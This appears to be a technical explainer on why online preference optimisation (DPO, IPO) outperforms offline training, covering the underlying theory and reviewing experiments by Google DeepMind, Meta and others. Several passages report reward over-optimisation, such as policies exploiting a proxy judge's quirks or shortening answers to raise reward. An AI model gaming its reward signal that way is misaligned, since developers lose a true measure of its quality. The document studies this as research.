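# Why online preference optimisation works better than its theory predicts

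## Online and offline preference training, and what theory promises for each

Preference optimisation is a stage in training large language models. A judge compares pairs of responses to the same prompt, and an algorithm makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. This stage usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. Developers rely on comparisons because they are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out.

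The older way to use such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It fits a separate reward model to the judgments, then trains the language model by trial and error to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Rafailov and colleagues replaced both steps with a single loss function and called the method direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO originally used a fixed collection of response pairs. Practitioners later found that the same loss tends to produce better models when the model generates the pairs during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) cites eight studies that report this advantage. Why such a simple change helps so much is a theoretical puzzle, and stating it exactly requires mathematics that nearly all these methods share.

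### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. Seen this way, the model is a policy. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l. Judges disagree with one another, so theorists treat each label as a random draw. The usual assumption about that draw is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a numerical reward r(x, y) and sets

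P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

Two responses with equal reward each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change them.

The assumption can fail even when judges rank responses consistently. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) states it as the condition that, for any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, each preference has odds of 4 to 1, so A must beat C with odds of 16 to 1, or about 94% of the time. If the judges prefer A to C only 85% of the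 time, no set of rewards can reproduce all three preference rates. The paper proves that a larger network cannot remove this kind of error.

### The KL-regularised objective and its solution

Training for reward alone would push a model towards whatever the reward estimate happens to favour, including its mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, which is the model as it stood before preference training. For a single prompt, the KL-regularised objective is

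J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses y drawn from π. The KL divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the same responses, and it equals zero only when the two policies agree. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Many theoretical papers use its inverse, η = 1/β, so a large η means a weak penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

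The objective has an exact solution. Multiply each reference probability by exp(η × reward), then rescale so that the results sum to one:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(η r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses. To see that this policy is the best one, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Putting this expression into J makes the terms in π_ref cancel, which leaves

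J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt).

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π = π_opt, so π_opt is the unique maximiser.

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and η = 2.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(2 × reward) | Product | Optimal probability | Optimal ÷ reference |
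|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.38 | 1.26 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.739 | 0.34 | 3.43 |

The products sum to about 2.154, and dividing each by that total gives the optimal probabilities. Response C has the highest reward, but B is still more likely because the reference policy gives B three times the probability of C. C becomes more likely than B only when η exceeds 2 log 3, or about 2.2.

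Always giving C would score poorly by this measure. It gets the full reward of 1, but its divergence from the reference policy is log 10 ≈ 2.30. At β = 0.5 that means a penalty of 1.15, which brings the total to −0.15. The untrained reference policy scores 0.25 and the optimal policy 0.38.

### The DPO and IPO losses

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since it sums over every possible text. RLHF gets round the difficulty by using reinforcement learning to approach π_opt step by step. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and that log Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt. When they substituted the expression for the reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, Z(x) cancelled:

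P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β log[π_opt(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π_opt(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)]).

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute. Replacing π_opt with the policy in training, and asking which policy makes the observed labels most probable, gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO(π) = −E[log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])],

where the average runs over the preference pairs. This is ordinary logistic regression, with β log(π/π_ref) in the role of the reward. Each training step pushes up the probability of the winner relative to that of the loser, and it pushes harder on pairs that the current policy ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

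In the example, the ratios for C and B are 3.43 and 1.26. Their logarithms differ by 1, and multiplying by β = 0.5 recovers the reward gap of 0.5. This policy fits the labels perfectly but still gives C less probability than B. Wills and colleagues stress that DPO concerns changes relative to the reference policy, and that both responses in a pair can lose probability while their ratio moves in the right direction. The lost probability then goes to other responses, which may not appear in the data.

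Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identified a different weakness in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If one response wins every comparison with another in the dataset, only an infinite reward gap fits the labels, and DPO drives the losing response's probability to zero whatever β is. Such data are common because a pair with a single label always looks unanimous, even if 20% of judges would have chosen the other response.

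Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the average probability of winning instead of a reward that the Bradley-Terry model infers. The comparison is with responses from a fixed distribution μ, and the KL penalty stays. The loss on a dataset of pairs becomes

L_IPO(π) = E[(log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] − η/2)²].

IPO's squared error pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards the finite value η/2, whereas DPO would widen it without limit. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and a judge always prefers the first, DPO ends up giving the first response a probability of 100% at any β. With pairs drawn uniformly, the IPO optimum gives it a probability of σ(η/2), which is 73% at η = 2.

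IPO's target depends on the source of the pairs, whereas DPO's ideal target does not under the Bradley-Terry model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives IPO's solution as the reference policy reweighted by exp(η × the average chance of beating a response from μ), where μ is the source of the pairs. Moving from a fixed dataset to fresh samples changes μ and therefore IPO's target. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes online IPO as equivalent to Nash-MD, an algorithm that seeks the equilibrium of a game between policies.

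### Offline, online and on-policy training

Offline training uses a fixed set of response pairs collected beforehand. In Rafailov and colleagues' recipe, the reference policy generates two responses to each prompt, people label which one they prefer, and training minimises the DPO loss on that dataset. Many developers instead reuse public datasets whose responses came from another model. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the reference policy on the preferred responses, so that it resembles the model that generated them.

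Online training generates and labels new responses as the policy changes. An on-policy sample is drawn from the current version of the policy. The two terms often go together, but *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "online" to describe whether new data keep arriving and "on-policy" to describe which model produced them. A training run that received newly written human answers every day would be online but not on-policy. In semi-online training, the model that generates responses receives the latest weights only every few steps, so its samples are slightly out of date.

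Online DPO in its simplest form repeats a short loop:

1. Start with the reference policy as the current policy.
2. Draw a batch of prompts and sample two responses to each from the current policy.
3. Ask a labeller which response in each pair is better.
4. Minimise the DPO loss on the labelled pairs, still measuring the penalty from the original reference policy.
5. Make the result the current policy and return to step 2.

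Theorists study several variants. Kim and colleagues update the policy on only the newest batch. Kang (*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, 2026) refits an explicit reward model to all the data collected so far, and shows that DPO passes through the same sequence of policies if every optimisation is exact. Wu, Yang and colleagues (*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, 2025) draw one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference policy.

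All three procedures are greedy in a technical sense. They sample from the KL-regularised policy that would be optimal if the current estimate were correct, with no bonus for trying responses whose quality is uncertain. The samples are still random, so in the three-response example a greedy learner that knew the true rewards would still produce the worst response 28% of the time.

The labeller in step 3 can be a person, a reward model or another language model. People are slow and expensive, which is the main reason early DPO was offline. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo and colleagues, 2024) made the loop practical by having a language model judge each new pair, and much of the later work follows this design. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that a choice between two responses captures only part of the information an AI judge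 can provide. In its experiments, the judge's numerical scores agreed with human opinion more often than its pairwise choices did.

The choice of labeller also affects how much a comparison can prove. If the offline run uses human labels and the online run uses AI labels, a better online result may come from the labels rather than the fresh samples. A reward model fitted to an old dataset adds no new human judgment, however many new responses it scores. Kim and colleagues note that repeated training against the same AI annotator can also lead to overfitting or degenerate behaviour. Their own theory, like most of the theory in this area, leaves these problems out by assuming that every label follows the true preference probabilities.

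### Coverage and regret

Two quantities recur in the theory. The first is coverage, which describes how well the sampling distribution that generated the data represents the responses the target policy favours. The simplest measure divides each response's probability under the target policy by its probability under the sampling distribution and takes the largest ratio. A value of 1 is perfect, and the value is infinite if the target policy uses some response that the data can never contain.

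In the example, the reference policy covers the optimal policy with a coefficient of 3.43, because of response C. Wu and colleagues apply the ratio to pairs, multiplying the two responses' values to get about 11.8. In practice, useful comparisons are rarer under the reference policy, where only 6% of pairs compare B with C, than under the optimal policy, where 26% do.

A condition on the probability ratio of every individual response is hard for real models to meet, because they have an astronomical number of possible responses. Kim and colleagues instead describe responses by numerical features and compare how widely those features vary under the two policies. Their coefficient is the smallest number C for which the variation under the target policy is at most C times the variation under the sampling policy in every direction of the feature space. C can be far smaller than the largest probability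 ratio, because a label on one response also gives information about others with similar features.

A learner's regret after T rounds is the sum of the amounts by which its policy in each round fell short of the best possible value. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. KL-regularised regret measures value by the objective J, so the benchmark is π_opt, which is random by design, rather than a policy that always gives the single best response.

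The formula for J from the previous derivation turns this shortfall into a distance between policies. The optimal policy scores β log Z(x), and any other policy π scores less by β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). Since β = 1/η,

J(π_opt) − J(π) = KL(π ‖ π_opt)/η,

averaged over prompts. Kang states the identity in this form for a learned policy. In the example, the reference policy's divergence from the optimal policy is 0.268. Half of that is 0.134, which is exactly the gap between its score of 0.25 and the optimal score of 0.384. The policy that always answers C has a larger regret, 0.535, despite never giving a worse answer. To bring KL-regularised regret to zero, a learner must match all the probabilities of the optimal policy, including those of mediocre responses.

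### Three reasons for surprise

Online DPO addresses a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives feedback only on the action it chose. In ordinary bandit problems, always taking the action that looks best is a mistake, because if the best action happens to do badly on its first trial, the learner may never try it again. Standard algorithms therefore explore deliberately. The most common principle, optimism in the face of uncertainty, adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions the learner knows little about.

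Online DPO has no such bonus. Adding one would be difficult because optimistic algorithms usually need confidence bounds, which Wu and colleagues note are typically infeasible to compute outside simple settings. The data varies only because sampling is random. Theorists long considered that inadequate, but Wu and colleagues have since proved that greedy sampling achieves regret that grows only logarithmically with T.

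Even the favourable guarantees can contain very large constants. The logarithmic bound includes a factor of exp(η), which is about 22,000 at Rafailov and colleagues' default of β = 0.1 (η = 10). The corresponding offline guarantee, from Wu and colleagues, is weaker still. For rewards between 0 and 1 and data from the reference policy, it requires a number of comparisons proportional to 6η · exp(2η + 1), which is about 79 billion at η = 10, before the terms for accuracy and the size of the model class.

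Real training runs succeed with far less data than the bound specifies. This does not contradict the theorem, because an upper bound gives a sufficient number of comparisons, not a necessary one, but it means the bound cannot explain the success. A better proof cannot remove the exponential in every case either. Kim and colleagues cite results by Xie, Foster and others showing that any learner that starts from an unfavourable reference policy needs exponentially many samples in η.

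Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that, when the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy, which does not depend on the distribution that generated the pairs. Given unlimited data that include every relevant response, and an optimiser that always finds the minimum, offline training would therefore reach the same policy as online training, and fresh samples would bring no gain. Swamy and colleagues build on equivalences of this kind and test them by experiment. In practice, data are finite and omit most possible responses, and optimisers are imperfect. Any explanation of the online advantage therefore has to show which of these departures from the theory matters and how sampling from the current policy makes up for it.

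## Same loss, different samples: Google DeepMind's comparison of 2024

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) measured the online advantage and tested the most obvious explanations for it. They gave an online and an offline learner the same starting model, loss and preference data. The main difference was the source of the response pairs.

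The online advantage is surprising because the online learner received no new human judgments. A learned model labelled the fresh samples, and that model had been trained on the same pairs that the offline learner used. In most reinforcement learning, an online learner benefits because the environment supplies new and correct rewards.

### How the experiment worked

For each dataset, the team followed the same procedure:

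1. Train a large "golden" preference model on the original human labels. From then on, this model replaces the human judges.
2. Relabel every pair in the dataset with the golden model's choice.
3. For the offline arm, train the policy on the relabelled pairs with the IPO loss.
4. For the online arm, train a smaller proxy preference model on the same relabelled pairs. Then sample new pairs from the current policy, label them with the proxy and apply the IPO loss.
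5. Ask the golden model how often each trained policy beats a fixed baseline.

The four datasets covered OpenAI's summarisation task, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness tasks, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbot answers. All the models belonged to Google's T5X family. The golden model had 11 billion parameters, while the policies and proxies had 770 million in the main experiments. The starting policy was trained to imitate both the winning and losing responses, so its samples resembled the offline data.

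A standard run used β = 0.1 and took 4,000 steps of 32 pairs each, or 128,000 pairs in all. At that β, IPO's target for the gap between the two log-ratios, η/2, is 5. (The paper's main formula gives this target as β/2, but its appendix implies η/2, which also fits its statement that a larger β means a stronger penalty.) The baseline policy had trained online with the golden model as labeller, so it was hard to beat. Each win rate came from 2,048 training prompts.

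### Why more training can make a model worse

A single final score would have been misleading, because preference training usually improves a model at first and then makes it worse. The learned judge only approximates the real one, and long training against it favours responses whose scores are too high. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

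Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, devised the golden-model design to measure the effect cheaply. Their gold reward model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of them. As reinforcement learning moved a policy away from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell. A simple formula fitted the curve:

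R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref),

and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy and its data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. The whole gain has disappeared by log d = a/b. The best policy therefore lies at 1/e of the distance at which training has achieved nothing, which is about 14% of the KL divergence at that point.

Tang's team found that their proxies became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the proxies' training data, which may explain the fall. Random noise in the proxy does not explain it. Gao and colleagues show that if the true reward and an independent error are both normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy reward still raises the true reward on average, though more slowly.

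Offline methods also over-optimise, although they have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters offline with DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC. Win rates rose and then fell in the same way, and runs with a weak KL penalty often peaked after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation. A fixed preference dataset is evidently also a proxy that training can over-optimise.

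### The size of the online advantage

Tang's team therefore compared whole curves of win rate against KL divergence from the starting policy, treating the divergence as a budget. On all four datasets, the win rates of both the online and offline policies rose and then fell as divergence increased, as expected. At equal divergence the online policy generally won more often, and its peak win rate was higher on every dataset. The advantage was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on Chatbot Arena and harmlessness. Tang and colleagues call it statistically significant, but they report the win rates only in plots.

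KL divergence is a questionable basis for comparing methods. Gao's team found that reinforcement learning produces far more of it than best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n responses, and they warn against using it to compare different methods. Their warning weakens Tang's comparison at equal divergence, even though both learners used the same loss. It doesn't affect the comparison of peak performance, where the online learner also did better.

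### Coverage and quality of the data

An online learner sees responses from a series of policies, so its advantage may simply come from more varied data. To test this, the team saved every pair from an online run, with the proxy's labels, and trained an offline learner on them. In the original order, the offline run almost exactly reproduced the online one, as expected. The researchers then shuffled the pairs without changing the responses or labels.

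On most tasks, the shuffled data gave little improvement over the ordinary offline dataset. Chatbot Arena was probably an exception, since the shuffled run there came much closer to the online result. Coverage is therefore not the whole explanation, since shuffling would otherwise not have hurt performance. Light shuffling did no visible harm, and performance dropped only when pairs moved far from their original position. Samples can evidently be slightly out of date without hurting performance, which the semi-online experiments in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) later examined directly.

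Coverage alone does not easily explain this, even in Song and colleagues' formal version. Shuffling a fixed set of pairs leaves the total loss unchanged, so the damage must come from the path that training takes. Either training stops before reaching the minimum, or many policies fit the pairs and the order affects which one training reaches.

Another possibility is that the offline responses were too poor to learn from. To test this, the team replaced them with pairs in which both responses came from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate. The golden model labelled these pairs, so the labels were better than those the online learner had received. Even with this data, up to 20,000 steps of offline training improved the starting policy only slightly, and its win rate stayed low.

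Tang's team also present this as a case that existing theory fails to predict, because the policy that IPO produces should improve on the policy μ that generated the data. They suggest that the theory fails because it assumes that μ can produce every possible response. The theoretical promise is weaker than that, however. IPO trades the win rate against μ for the KL penalty, and μ is itself a candidate that ties with itself, so the ideal solution must satisfy

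win rate against μ ≥ 1/2 − β · KL(μ ‖ π_ref).

At β = 0.1, this guarantees nothing once μ's divergence from the reference policy reaches 5. The experiment refutes the theorem less clearly than it refutes the practical hope that good data makes a good offline policy.

### Better at classifying, worse at generating

In DPO and IPO, the log-ratio to the reference policy acts as a reward, so researchers can measure how well a trained policy classifies preference pairs. The next hypothesis was that the proxy preference model classifies pairs better than an offline policy does, and that the online policy improves by learning from it.

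The results supported half of this. The proxies classified their training data with 70–90% accuracy, while offline policies of the same size peaked at about 70%. The proxies also classified the online policy's samples more accurately than either the online or the offline policies did. Swamy and colleagues later based an explanation on the idea that judging responses is easier to learn than producing them.

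The proposed link between classification accuracy and performance did not hold. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. Online policies wrote better responses than offline ones, even though they classified just under 50% of the original pairs correctly, compared with 60–70% for the offline policies. These measurements came from single runs, but Rafailov and colleagues got similar results across many settings in their 2024 experiments. At any one model size, they found no discernible relationship between a policy's accuracy as a classifier and the quality of its responses.

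The IPO loss allows this split because it constrains only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. Suppose the starting policy gives each response in a pair a probability of 1%. Training could reduce the winner to 0.1% and the loser to about 0.0007%. The gap between their log-ratios would then be 5, the target at β = 0.1, and the policy would classify the pair correctly. But it would be a tenth as likely to write the winning response, and the lost probability would go to responses outside the pair.

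Something similar happened in the experiments, where the probability of the dataset's winning responses fell in every run and fell most in the offline ones. When responses gain probability in online training, they soon appear in the model's samples and get labelled, which helps correct the model. Offline training provides no such feedback. However, online training puts little pressure on the model to classify the old pairs well, because its training data keep moving away from them.

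A fall in these probabilities does not by itself mean that training has failed. When the reference policy has learned to imitate the winning responses, those responses resemble its own samples. The average log-ratio on samples from the reference policy equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), so it has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues found in the same 2024 study that as the probability of winning responses declines, win rates first improve and then deteriorate.

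Neither the online nor the offline policies came close to the theoretical optimum. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the ideal IPO policy would rank every pair correctly, including pairs of its own responses, but the trained policies ranked their own samples no better than chance.

### The loss function and the size of the model

If contrastive losses can lower the probability of good responses, the loss itself might cause the online advantage. Tang's team tested this with a loss they call Best-of-2, which raises the probability of the winning response and ignores the loser. The online advantage persisted on two of the three datasets. On the third, Chatbot Arena, the offline learner matched the online one and did slightly better at high divergence.

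The contrastive loss was therefore not the sole cause, but changing it altered the earlier result on coverage. With Best-of-2, the shuffled online data performed about as well as the online run. The order of the data seems to matter mainly when the loss compares two responses, while having the right responses in the dataset may be enough when the loss simply imitates the winners.

The last hypothesis was that larger policies would close the gap between offline and online learning. The team repeated the comparison on three tasks with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters. They scored each method by the 90th percentile of performance across its runs, divided by the online result for the same model size. On two of the three tasks, the offline learner trained on shuffled online data came considerably closer to the online result as the policy grew. With ordinary offline data, the gap narrowed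 much more slowly.

Tang's team count this as evidence against the hypothesis, but it supports that conclusion only tentatively. The larger policies used smaller batches and fewer training steps. They also kept the same 770-million-parameter proxy, which may have limited how far the online learner could improve. The researchers expected a larger proxy to widen the gap again but did not test this. Three model sizes are also too few to show whether the gap eventually disappears.

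### Responses close to the starting policy

Finally, the team varied the offline data more systematically. They generated responses from the starting policy and from the online policy after 800 and 4,000 steps, then had the golden model label each new pair. The original dataset approximated the case where both responses came from the starting policy.

| Source of the two responses | Close to the starting policy? | Difference between the responses | Result of offline training |
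|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Both | Small | Hard to beat |
| Starting policy and step 800 | One | Large | Similar to the original; the better choice varies by task |
| Step 800 and step 4,000 | Neither | Large | Worse than pairs that include the starting policy |
| Both from step 4,000 | Neither | Small | Win rate stays low |

How close the responses were to the starting policy mattered more than their quality or the contrast between them. Tang and colleagues interpret data close to the starting policy as a copy of the first stage of online training, when the current policy is still the starting policy. Choosing offline data this way is a useful rule, but the evidence for it comes mostly from how badly the distant data performed. Pairs that combined responses from the starting policy with responses from step 800 did not consistently beat the original dataset.

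Later offline work often uses data of this kind. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes generating a batch of the model's own responses before training and mixing them with older data, which avoids calling a judge during training. *OffSeeker* (2026), a project on research agents, built about 21,000 pairs by sampling several attempts at each task from the starting model and pairing the best with the worst.

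### What the experiment leaves open, and later results

The exact win rates are now mainly of historical interest. T5X models are old and small by current standards. The golden model both supplied the labels and judged the results, so a policy that exploited its quirks would have looked better than it was. The study also could not test how well either method handles new prompts, because all the evaluation prompts came from the training set.

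The tuning was uneven, but that probably didn't create the result. For the offline learner, the team tried three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths, and pooled the results. The online learner kept one configuration throughout. However, that configuration came partly from earlier work with extensive tuning on the summarisation task, so the online learner benefited from prior tuning on one of the datasets where its lead was largest. The team also did not equalise compute, and online training uses additional compute for sampling and for a proxy model.

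Developers still treat the choice between offline and online DPO as an open practical question. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which documents a recent family of open models, tests both methods and combinations of the two. Several later comparisons support the original finding, even outside language. In *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), online DPO for an image generator beat offline DPO on all five measures of win rate against the original model, by 3 to 19 percentage points. The preferred images in the offline dataset were generally of higher quality than the generated ones, which supports Tang's conclusion that quality alone is not enough.

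*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compares online and offline DPO on protein structure prediction, with a limited number of calls to a scoring function. At 1,000 calls, online DPO reached an average score of 0.708 on a measure of structural similarity, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. With only 100 calls, the difference was negligible. Apparently, an online learner needs enough feedback to change its policy before fresh samples help.

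Online training does not always do better. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, offline DPO raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average on Danish tasks by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline. The researchers blame over-optimisation, saying the online run kept amplifying the biases of a reward model separate from the policy being trained. They did not isolate that cause, and the effects were small. The offline pairs also came from the model's own generations, the kind of data that had worked best for Tang's offline learner.

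*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) qualifies the conclusion about data quality. High-quality offline data with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.003) produced the best results of any setting in that study. Tang's team never used a β below 0.1. The two methods use different losses, so their β values are not strictly comparable, but the direction of the effect fits the inequality for IPO, under which a weaker penalty leaves a policy freer to move towards good responses that its starting version would rarely produce.

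## How fresh the samples must be: the semi-online experiments of 2025

Tang's shuffling experiment suggested that training samples can be slightly out of date. Developers care how old the samples can be, because a generator that doesn't have to wait for every weight update can produce many responses in parallel. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, researchers at Meta and New York University varied the age of the samples directly and tested whether DPO performs worse than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

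### The synchronisation interval

The generator, which produces the responses, receives the learner's current weights every s training steps. Training is fully online at s = 1, offline at s = ∞ and semi-online in between.

Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. Even the offline run trained on responses from this starting model, the kind of data that was hard to beat in Tang's offline runs. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the samples' age, not the effect of training on another model's responses.

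The experiments used one task with checkable answers and one without. The checkable task was mathematics, with about 261,000 problems from the public NuminaMath collection. A program compared each final answer with the reference answer. Each preference pair consisted of one correct and one incorrect response, both picked at random, and the learner skipped any problem whose responses were all correct or all wrong. Fresh samples added new and reliable information here, unlike in Tang's experiment, where the labeller relied only on the old preference data.

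The other task was general conversation, with 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair. GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o then judged the trained models on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

The team compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward. GRPO then trains the model to make above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely.

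| Training method | MATH500 accuracy (%) | NuminaMath accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%), GPT-4-1106 as judge | Arena-Hard score, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
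| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

### How much of the gain survives

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5.0 points on MATH500 and 3.2 points on NuminaMath. Semi-online DPO with s = 100 kept all of this advantage on MATH500 and about 90% of it on NuminaMath, although the learner trained on about 6,400 pairs between synchronisations.

The chat results are less regular. At s = 10, semi-online DPO kept 95% of the online advantage on AlpacaEval but only 39% on Arena-Hard. At s = 5, it kept 85% and 95% respectively. The percentages don't fall steadily as the samples get older, so some of the variation is probably noise. The published error margins include variation from sampling and judging answers, but not variation between repeated training runs.

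The tolerance for old samples also has limits. On the chat task, the team found training too unstable at s = 100 with the settings they used. One pass through all 1,000 prompts took only about 32 steps, so at s = 100 the learner would have gone through them about three times before the generator changed.

One difference in the maths runs complicates the comparison with offline DPO. The semi-online and online learners replaced the reference policy with the current policy at each synchronisation, whereas the offline learner kept the original. If every round of training reached its optimum, k rounds with a refreshed reference would give

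π_k(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(kη r(x, y)),

which is the solution for a KL penalty of β/k. Refreshing the reference therefore weakens the penalty, and some of the gain on maths may come from that instead of from fresh samples. It can't explain the chat results, because all the DPO runs there kept a fixed reference and the online advantage was still large.

The refresh also kept training stable. Without it, responses in online maths runs became extremely short and accuracy fell. Short answers were more often correct early in training, which evidently led the learner to shorten its answers too much.

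In the stable online and semi-online maths runs, the probability of the winning responses did not fall much, and adding a loss term to keep it high did not help. But in Tang's runs, that probability always fell.

Even with fresh samples, online DPO on chat prompts alone reduced MATH500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and maths prompts in one run avoided this loss, and the model scored 57.3% on MATH500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard.

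### DPO against a policy-gradient loss

GRPO is a policy-gradient method, which means it estimates which direction of change in the model's parameters would increase the expected reward and moves them that way. Lowering DPO's loss, by contrast, is not guaranteed to increase the expected reward, so one might expect DPO to do worse than GRPO even with fresh samples.

Online DPO and GRPO differed by less than a point on both maths benchmarks in the table. DPO led by 8 points on AlpacaEval, and GRPO led by 4 on Arena-Hard. Too few samples didn't explain why GRPO showed no clear advantage, since raising the group size from 8 to 12 responses left MATH500 accuracy about the same. The team also tried DPO on every pairing of correct and incorrect responses, and a loss that combined this version with GRPO, but neither made a substantial difference.

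The formulas suggest why the two methods performed so similarly on maths. For one pair, DPO moves the parameters in the direction

β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)],

where m is the gap between the two log-ratios, multiplied by β. Fully online DPO refreshed the reference at every step of the maths runs, so the policy and its reference were identical when the learner computed each update. That makes m zero and σ(−m) one half. Now suppose GRPO samples one correct response with reward 1 and one incorrect response with reward 0. Subtracting the average leaves +1/2 and −1/2, so GRPO's update is

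½ · [∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)],

apart from a small KL term. The two updates point in the same direction and differ only in size. The actual GRPO runs used larger groups, so the methods were not equivalent, but online DPO was close to a policy-gradient method.

The team ran GRPO only with fresh samples, so the experiments do not show whether it tolerates old ones as well as DPO does. The KL settings also differed, with β = 0.001 for GRPO and between 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO. All the results come from one starting model, and other models respond quite differently to their own samples.

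### Models that learn less from their own responses

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared a model's own responses with those in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They trained three models for two rounds and tried every order of the two data sources. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs, so the labels did not favour either source.

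Their "on-policy" responses come from the model as it was at the start of each round. The Meta team would call a single round of this training offline. One study therefore tests the effect of the age of a model's own samples, and the other tests whether to use the model's own samples at all.

The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for judges' tendency to favour long answers. "Dataset" means UltraFeedback, and "own" means the model's own responses.

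| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Dataset | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Dataset, then dataset | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Dataset, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then dataset | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

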